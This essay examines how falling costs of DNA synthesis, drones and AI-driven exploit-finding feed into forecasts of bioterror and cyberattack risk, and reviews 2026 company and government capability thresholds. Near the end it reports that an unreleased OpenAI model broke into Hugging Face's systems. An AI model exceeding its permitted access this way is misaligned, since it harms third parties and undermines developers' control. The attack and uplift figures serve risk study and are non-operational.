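| Sudden breaks | Moderate: slower decline by 2014 | Serious: sellers withheld images in 2026 | Moderate: new jamming and guidance | Serious: much stronger AI models in 2026 |
| Too few points | Moderate: patchy after 2017 | Serious: six price lists from several sellers | Serious: two estimates of cost per casualty | Serious: a few offers per broker |
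| Adversary who adapts | Moderate: customer screening | Moderate: delays and refusals | Serious: jamming, nets and dispersal | Serious: fixes and stronger defences |

DNA synthesis comes out best, and it is the record that produced a forecast 130 times too low.

### Does AI make past rates a worse guide?

The random-walk model's central assumption is that drift is constant, and a forecast about AI shows how much an error in the drift can matter. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast when AI would match human abilities by extrapolating spending, the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she expected effective computing power to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 700.

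Most of the error came from Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would add about 30% a year, when the later estimate was 200%. Her main source was a paper with six data points on an image-recognition task that turned out to be too easy to represent frontier AI. When another analyst put newer estimates into an updated version of her model, its central date moved from 2043 to 2030.

Rates may also have changed since then. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) notes that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of AI ability fell about threefold a year in data from 2012 to 2023, and estimates that it fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. Some of the difference arises because only the newer estimate includes improvements made after a model's initial training.

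Other people see a slowdown in similar data. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI models can complete, and estimates that progress was fastest in June 2025. Mythos Preview's tenfold lead over an earlier 2026 model at writing exploits doesn't look like a slowdown, though it comes from a different test. An exponential and an S-curve can both fit a short record, but they soon give very different forecasts.

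Past rates of decline are probably a much worse guide to the cost of finding software flaws than they used to be. AI now does much of the searching, so the cost depends on how quickly models improve. This argument is weaker for DNA, drones and satellite images, because someone still has to make the DNA and drones and take the pictures. AI has increased orders for DNA, but Twist's entry price hasn't changed.

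### What a forecaster can do

If AI has recently changed the rate at which costs fall, one option is to use only recent data and forecast only a few years ahead. With K = 0.2 taken from an outside source and no autocorrelation, estimating the drift from three yearly changes instead of ten widens the range for a three-year forecast only slightly, from 1.5 times to 1.6. For a ten-year forecast, it widens the range from 2.4 times to 3.7.

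Forecasting each part of the cost separately also helps, as it did for wind power. Suppose something costs $100, half for a component that gets 20% cheaper each year and half for labour, whose cost stays the same. The total initially falls by 10% a year. Extending that trend for 20 years gives about $12, but adding up the two parts gives about $51.

The forecaster should also treat the rate as a range and try more than one model. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, found that equally defensible models gave substantially different projections even with the same learning rate. For gene synthesis, the choice of prices matters just as much. Depending on which 2014 and 2026 prices are compared, the halving time ranges from 5.3 to 66 years, so the price after another ten years could be anywhere from 27% to 90% of today's, even without random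 shocks.

When a technology's cost record is too short, data from other technologies can supply some of the missing information, as the straight-line fit for K did for genes. Forecasters can also ask experts how complex a technology is and how much each unit needs customizing, then use the learning rates of similar technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* tested this method against the past costs of solar and wind power, and the projected ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83% to 100%. This result is encouraging for hardware such as drones, but the tests did not include a technology that an opponent was trying to counter.

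## How cost trends enter risk forecasts

Lower costs can raise a forecast of harm by increasing the number of people able to attack, the number of attempts by people who were already able, the share of attempts that succeed, or the damage per success. Most published models do not include a price for any of these. They start with estimates of how many people are capable or how often they would succeed, so the reader has to connect those estimates to a cost curve.

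### From capable people to epidemics

Luca Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates the annual probability that one person acting alone will start an epidemic. It uses past cases, expert judgement and base rates (how often comparable events have happened) to estimate how many people would get past the barriers to doing so. If AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, Righetti estimates that the annual probability would rise from 0.15% to about 1%.

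Cheaper DNA would change this result only by increasing the number of capable people. A forecaster using DNA prices over time would first have to estimate that effect, which may be close to zero if skill is the limiting factor.

The result also depends on what share of graduates were already capable without AI. If the risk is proportional to the number of capable graduates and AI changes nothing else, a 10-point rise in that share multiplies the risk by 6.7 only if the starting share was about 1.8%. The same rise would triple the risk from a starting share of 5% and multiply it by 21 from 0.5%. Active Site's trial provides some evidence about the starting share, since 6.6% of its beginners completed the core tasks without AI. But they had a fully equipped laboratory, and with five successes among 76 people, the 95% interval runs from roughly 2% to 15%.

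### Asking forecasters for the probability

Surveys skip the barriers and ask for the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from 2025, questioned 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. They forecast the risk that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that risk would change under various conditions. These are the experts' medians:

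| Condition | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

In the median forecast, the safeguards remove almost 90% of the risk that AI adds. Cost enters the forecasts only implicitly, through each expert's assumptions about how many people would try and succeed.

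Oddly, experts forecast a larger increase in risk if AI scored well on a written test than if it enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus. The difference may be noise, or the experts may have taken the high score as a sign that AI in general would be far more advanced, and forecast the overall risk in that scenario instead of the effect of one ability.

Later forecasts fit that explanation. OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists by April 2025, although most participants had not expected this until after 2030. If the test score itself multiplied the risk by five, forecasts made after that should have been near 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts in connection with Active Site's trial, the median forecast for a similar outbreak was again 0.3%. The two surveys used different groups and slightly different definitions, so this comparison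 is only a rough check.

The trial's results then changed the forecasts slightly. Of the 65 people who answered a second time, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also estimated the risk given hypothetical repeats of the trial with newer models. Their median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did.

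Those three answers lie close to a straight line, with a fixed risk of 0.2% plus 0.02 percentage points for every point of success. The fixed part makes sense because the definition includes laboratory accidents, which don't depend on how well beginners do. On this line, a 10-point rise in success adds 0.2 points of risk, about a quarter of the 0.85 points in Righetti's model. But his 10 points refer to making a complex virus, which is harder than the trial's tasks, so the two estimates may differ by less than this suggests.

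The medians also don't show how widely forecasters disagreed. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter of forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher.

### Extrapolating from past deaths

Earlier models relied more heavily on history. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) used three methods to estimate the chance that biological weapons would cause human extinction. The first, an informal survey at a 2008 conference, gave 2% by 2100, or about 0.02% a year. The second started from a risk assessment of laboratory research on dangerous pathogens and assumed that one in 10,000 pandemics resulting from such research would lead to extinction. It gave an annual risk of between 1.6 and 80 in 100 million.

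For the third estimate, they used a power law from studies of terrorism with chemical and biological weapons:

share of attacks that kill more than N people = N^(−0.5)

Under this rule, about 14 attacks in a million would kill more than five billion people. If there is one attack a year and such a disaster has a 10% chance of ending in extinction, the annual extinction risk is 1.4 in a million. The conference survey's figure is about 14,000 times the lowest of these estimates.

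None of the three models includes cost or skill. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say their models leave out the main source of future risk, technology that could "radically democratize the ability to build advanced bioweapons", because including it would have meant relying on more contentious arguments. A forecaster could add a cost trend to the third model by increasing the number of attacks, and doubling the attacks would double the risk. But with better tools, a larger share of attacks might also be very deadly. Lowering the model's exponent from 0.5 to 0.4 to reflect this raises the estimate ninefold, and no price series shows how the exponent will change.

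*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) includes technology through the probability that each step of an AI model's advice would work. For its cumulative score, it bases the rate of attempts on the number of mass murders in 2017, which was 30, so the rate would stay the same even if an attempt became free.

### Pricing the stages of a cyberattack

Of these models, Google DeepMind's framework for cyberattacks comes closest to including the true cost of an attempt. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger from AI in this field is a collapse in the cost of attack stages that used to need a lot of time or expertise. They propose tracking a "basket of cyber goods", much as statisticians track a basket of groceries to measure inflation. The basket would contain typical kinds of attack, and tests of new AI models would show which stages had become cheaper.

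To learn which stages of an attack were expensive before AI, researchers asked ten security experts at Google what it would take to repeat 13 major past attacks. The experts estimated the days of work and direct expenses for each stage, and the researchers valued the labour using a salary of $500,000. Preparing the tools accounted for an average of 36% of the cost, and gathering information about the target accounted for 19%.

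If AI made tool preparation free and changed nothing else, an attack with these average shares would cost 36% less, and a fixed budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. The total cost would fall by 90% only if several stages became cheap.

The dollar amounts are less reliable than the shares. Criminals may work for far less than $500,000 a year. The last stage, in which attackers carry out their goal, cost an average of $525,000 in the cases where it was a bottleneck, but that average falls to $16,500 if the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020 is excluded.

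Defenders can use the framework to see where AI might save attackers the most effort. It doesn't produce a probability, because it doesn't estimate how many people would attack at the lower cost or how much damage they would do.

### SaferAI's nine scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, from the organisation SaferAI, estimates expected harm in nine scenarios, from simple phishing to state espionage. For each scenario, it multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the probability of success, and the damage per success. The modellers first estimate these factors for a world without useful AI. Experts then estimate how each would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks in two tests of hacking ability. A computer draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to produce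 a distribution of annual losses.

These models express only the victims' damage in dollars and have no separate variable for the attacker's spending. An expert who thinks AI will double the number of phishing criminals may be thinking of cheaper labour, but only the doubling enters the model. If the price of AI then fell by 90%, the expert would have to make a new estimate.

With AI capabilities at their late-2025 level, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. No factor was the largest contributor in every scenario, and attempts per attacker was not the largest in any. AI appeared to reduce the risk in the other two scenarios, large-company ransomware and state espionage, but this is probably partly a result of the method. Language models simulating experts supplied most of the estimates, and their ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those for the world without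 AI, which lowered the average loss.

Nine human experts also estimated one scenario, ransomware against small companies. They expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The human and simulated experts mostly agreed about probabilities but disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers. The report advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

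Anterola and colleagues use a similar model to estimate that giving the public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in cybercrime losses. They chose the inputs themselves as illustrations. The estimate scales with their figure for existing losses, $500 billion a year, which has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Varying that figure alone across the interval gives estimates from about $14 billion to $136 billion. The estimate also leaves out defenders' use of AI. About 73% of the added losses come from common crimes such as phishing, where they think AI defences are most mature. If defences prevented three-quarters of these added losses, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

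### One chain from cost to probability

An invented example shows how much each input can matter. Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that some type of serious attack will succeed at least once in a year. *Dark Speculation* (2025) considers a model from insurance, in which harmful events arrive at random and each causes a random loss. If the actor-pool model gives an expected λ successes a year, then

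annual probability of at least one success = 1 − e^(−λ)

The central values are 20,000 people able to pay for and carry out an attempt, one in 100,000 of them willing, one attempt per willing person every five years, and a 5% chance that an attempt succeeds. These give an average of 0.2 willing people and 0.04 attempts a year, so λ is 0.002 and the annual probability of at least one success is about 0.2%. If each success causes $2 billion of damage, the expected loss is $4 million a year.

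The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input | Range | Annual probability | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able | 10,000 to 40,000 | 0.1% to 0.4% | $2m to $8m |
| Share willing | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% to 2% | $0.4m to $40m |
| Attempts per year | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1% to 0.4% | $2m to $8m |
| Probability of success | 1% to 25% | 0.04% to 1% | $0.8m to $20m |
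| Damage per success | $0.5bn to $8bn | 0.2% | $1m to $16m |

If the inputs vary independently, the share of people willing accounts for about 60% of the uncertainty in the forecast probability, measured as variance on a logarithmic scale. The probability of success accounts for 29%, and the number of people able and the number of attempts account for about 5% each.

Suppose that the cost of an attempt halves every five years, and that each halving doubles the number of people able to make one. The probability rises from 0.2% to 0.4% in five years and 0.8% in ten. Moving the share willing from its central value to its high one raises λ as much as almost 17 years of this decline, so a forecaster might know the cost trend very well and still know little about the level of risk.

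These ranges are invented, and different ranges would give a different ranking. If a police force had good records of who was willing, the probability of success might be the largest source of uncertainty instead. But a cost trend can be the main source of uncertainty only if people know the other inputs better than they usually do.

### Objections to multiplying estimates

Critics say such a model turns several guesses into one number that looks more reliable than any of them. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called the research on AI and biological risk nascent and often speculative. Since then, the evidence has improved on uplift but not on intent. People who intend mass harm hide it, and they may be too few for a survey to find.

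The inputs may also depend on each other. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found that most current models assume independence, usually without justification. Increasing the number of inputs from five to ten raises the number of pairs that might be related from ten to 45.

In the invented example, treating the four inputs that set the probability as independent gives a combined range of roughly 0.01% to 4%. If they all tended to be high or low together, the range would be 0.001% to 33%. An expert who underestimates attackers in general could easily get several inputs wrong in the same direction.

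Nobody can score the final probability estimate within a useful time. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual probability of an attack at 0.02% and another puts it at 2%. Ten years without an attack would be only about 1.2 times as likely if the first forecaster were right as if the second were. It would take about 150 years without an attack to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1, and the technology would have changed many times by then.

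Some intermediate forecasts can be scored, and they have been inaccurate. Experts thought AI would take years longer than it did to match top virologists on a written test, then overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory trial. The virologists' median forecast was that 40% of participants with AI would complete the trial's core tasks, and the superforecasters' was 16%, but only 5.2% did. Since experts underestimated AI on the test and overestimated it in the laboratory, a forecaster can't correct both errors by raising or lowering every estimate.

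### What a rough model is good for

Defenders of these models reply that people who refuse to write down a probability still act as though they had one. A government that spends nothing on a risk, for example, is treating it as small. Critics can also dispute a particular number in a written model, such as the share willing, more easily than they can dispute a vague warning. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that the US nuclear regulator also uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can do the same for a general-purpose AI system.

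Comparing policies is easier than estimating the risk itself. In the invented example, a safeguard that halves the probability of success also roughly halves the annual risk, whatever share of people are willing to make an attempt. If another safeguard costs the same but reduces that probability by only a tenth, the forecaster can choose between them without knowing anything about intent.

Deciding whether to buy either safeguard requires an estimate of intent. Halving the probability of success saves $2 million a year at the central values, but the saving falls to $200,000 if the share of people willing to cause harm is at the low end of its range and rises to $20 million if it is at the high end. A safeguard that achieves this for $1 million a year would therefore be worth buying at the central and high estimates, but not at the low one.

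A model can also give early warning of rising risk. If the probability of success in repeated trials rose from 5% to 20%, the estimated risk would roughly quadruple before anyone had attacked. This works only for inputs that researchers keep measuring. Jackson and colleagues also warn that comparing risk with a world without AI will become harder as attackers use AI routinely.

### Thresholds in 2026

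AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards when a model reaches them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, tracks biological and chemical capabilities that can "reduce barriers" to making weapons. A model reaches its High level for cyber risk if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Both phrases imply falling costs, but the thresholds don't include a price or a probability.

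*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) objects that thresholds of this kind are proxies for risk that don't measure its likelihood or severity, and that they often leave out external factors such as who the attackers are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly criticizes thresholds that come with no probabilities. As a remedy, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes combining the evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that a company can update as new results arrive. An estimated risk above a set level would then trigger a pause or an audit.

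Companies have often acted when they could not rule out a capability. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having High biological capability, although it said it lacked definitive evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached Critical, the highest level. That level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

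Later that month, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting the framework after another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The threshold led to action, but nobody had published an estimate of how much the pause would reduce the risk.

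In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels, which call for assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk is significant but not yet critical (*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*).

The same capability can trigger one company's safety policy and not another's. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed every step in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. OpenAI classified its model as High and introduced safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold to trigger, but the company still restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

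Governments have set numerical thresholds for harm but not for its probability. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both regulate developers of advanced AI, define catastrophic risk using thresholds of more than 50 people harmed or $1 billion in damage. The California law penalises a company for breaking its own safety framework, not for missing a common standard. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act requires signatories to model systemic risks by "state of the art" methods but, as Jackson and colleagues note, doesn't specify those methods. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarises how the company complies with the code.

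Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for cyber risk. A model would trigger safeguards if it completed the whole 32-step attack in at least some test attempts, using no more than 100 million tokens per attempt. They fix the number of tokens because success rates keep rising as models use more. For biological risk, they found too little evidence to propose any number.

A limit in tokens also ties the threshold to the price of tokens. If tokens became ten times cheaper, an attacker could buy a billion of them for what 100 million cost today. The same model that failed the official test might then succeed for an attacker who spent no more than before. Regulators could prevent this by setting the limit in dollars, so that the test allowed more tokens whenever their price fell.
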